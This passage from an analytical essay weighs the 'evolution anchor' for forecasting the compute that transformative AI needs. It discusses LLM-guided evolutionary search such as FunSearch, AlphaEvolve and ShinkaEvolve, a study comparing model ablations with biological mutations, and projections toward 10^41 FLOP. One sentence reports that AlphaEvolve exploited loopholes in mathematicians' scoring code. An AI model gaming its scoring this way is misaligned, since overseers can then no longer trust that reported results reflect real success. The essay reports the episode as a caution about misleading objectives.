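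Pope concludes that forecasters should not use evolution at all to predict how fast AI will develop. His argument is a good reason not to expect AI progress to follow the pattern of human history, but it is a weaker objection to the evolution anchor, which requires only that people could copy evolution's method if nothing better were available. His description of evolution as extremely wasteful even supports the idea that 10^41 is too high. However, the estimate can't be reduced in direct proportion to the billions of discarded adjustments, because natural selection was using those lifetimes to test the genes. A search that selects among learners still has to let each candidate learn for a while before judging it.

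### Evolution with a language model proposing the changes

The closest modern relative of breeding keeps selection but replaces random mutation with a language model. Bernardino Romera-Paredes, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this method, called FunSearch, in 2023. A programmer supplies a simple working program and a way to score it. The language model is given some of the best programs so far and writes a new one, the computer scores it, and good programs join the pool used for later prompts. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points of a grid as possible without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, and the previous record was 496. A search typically took around a million proposed programs.

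DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, can change whole files of code instead of one short function, and it uses stronger language models. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which shortened their training by about 1%. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals, while FunSearch needed about a million.

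Later that year Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI reported that their system, ShinkaEvolve, had improved the record for packing 26 circles into a square after only 150 proposals.

| System | Source of variation | Problem | Variants tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida, 2003 | Random copying errors | The EQU operation, with rewards for simpler steps | About 27 million per success |
| FunSearch, 2023 | Language model | Cap sets in eight dimensions | About a million |
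| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Stronger language models | Matrix multiplication and others | Thousands |
| ShinkaEvolve, 2025 | Several language models | Packing 26 circles | 150 |

The number of variants falls by five orders of magnitude down the table, but the drop doesn't measure a speed-up because each system worked on a different problem. The number of variants is also a poor measure of computation. AlphaEvolve could use around 100 hours of computing to test one candidate. On a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a few thousand such tests take about 10^24 FLOP, and training the language models beforehand took far more.

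Selection still contributed to AlphaEvolve's results, which got worse when DeepMind's researchers switched off the evolutionary part and had the model keep revising the original program. They also got worse with a weaker language model. Most of the saving probably comes from the model's proposals, because a random change to a program usually breaks it, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of working code. Breeders can't get this saving because they choose among the mutations that happen to arise, so the breeding experiments don't measure it. It should be counted under the number of candidates in the cost formula, not the speed of trait change.

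All of these problems come with a working starting program and a score that a computer can check, but nobody has a comparable score for general intelligence. Even on problems with such scores, mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on a larger collection found that it exploited loopholes in their scoring code, another case of a misleading objective.

### Are engineers' changes better than mutations?

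In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (April 2026), Spiro tries to measure the advantage of designed changes directly. Spiro collected 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. An ablation removes or alters one part of an AI model to find out how much that part matters. Spiro treated each ablation as a mutation and compared the effects with published data on mutations in viruses, yeast, fruit flies, humans and other organisms.

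Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% made the model worse, 19% made little difference and 13% made it better. In the organisms, only 1 to 6% of mutations were beneficial. The pattern of effects was similar in both, with many small effects and a few very harmful ones. Spiro concludes that the structure of the problem determines this pattern, and that directed search mainly raises the share of changes that help.

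At face value, 13% against 1 to 6% means that engineers find improvements 2 to 13 times as often as random mutation does. If progress depended only on the number of beneficial changes, the discount would be 0.3 to 1.1 orders of magnitude, close to the tenfold speed-up in breeding. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because researchers usually remove components to show that each one was worth adding, not to improve the model. When a model gets better without a component, the researchers have found a flaw in a finished design.

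The 13% figure is also doubtful. Spiro collected 140 experiments by hand, all of them removals, and none was beneficial. A language model extracted the other 795, and 15.3% of those were beneficial. He attributes the difference to substitutions that the manual collection missed. But the 13% covers only removals, so about 17% of the extracted removals must have been beneficial, against none of the manual ones. One possible cause is measures such as error rates, where a lower number is better. His formula would count a rise in errors as an improvement unless the extraction reversed the sign.

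The biological evidence also has weaknesses. Spiro had data on individual mutations for only two of the organisms and reconstructed the rest from summary statistics. He concedes that removing parts from any complicated machine, such as an airliner, might give a similar pattern.

### What remains of the ceiling

No training run has shown that transformative AI needs less than the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP, but the steady gains from runs at 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP make a requirement close to that anchor look less likely than it did in 2020. If current methods succeed, the anchor will have been a valid upper bound but of no practical use. It matters only if they stall and people have to use some kind of evolutionary search instead.

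In that case the discount matters again. If the largest run starts at 10^27 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, it would reach the generous case's 10^29 in about three years, the middle case's 10^36 in about 13, and 10^41 in about 20. A run of 10^41 FLOP would be 100 trillion times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, which no plausible supply of chips and electricity could support. Without a large discount, the anchor describes a search that people could not run in the foreseeable future.

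Language models also weaken the objection that evolution on Earth may have produced human intelligence by luck. They learn from human writing, which is a product of any unlikely steps on the way to human intelligence, so the improbability of those steps adds nothing to the computation they need. A search that starts from simple nervous systems would have to repeat those steps, so the luck correction still applies to it in full.
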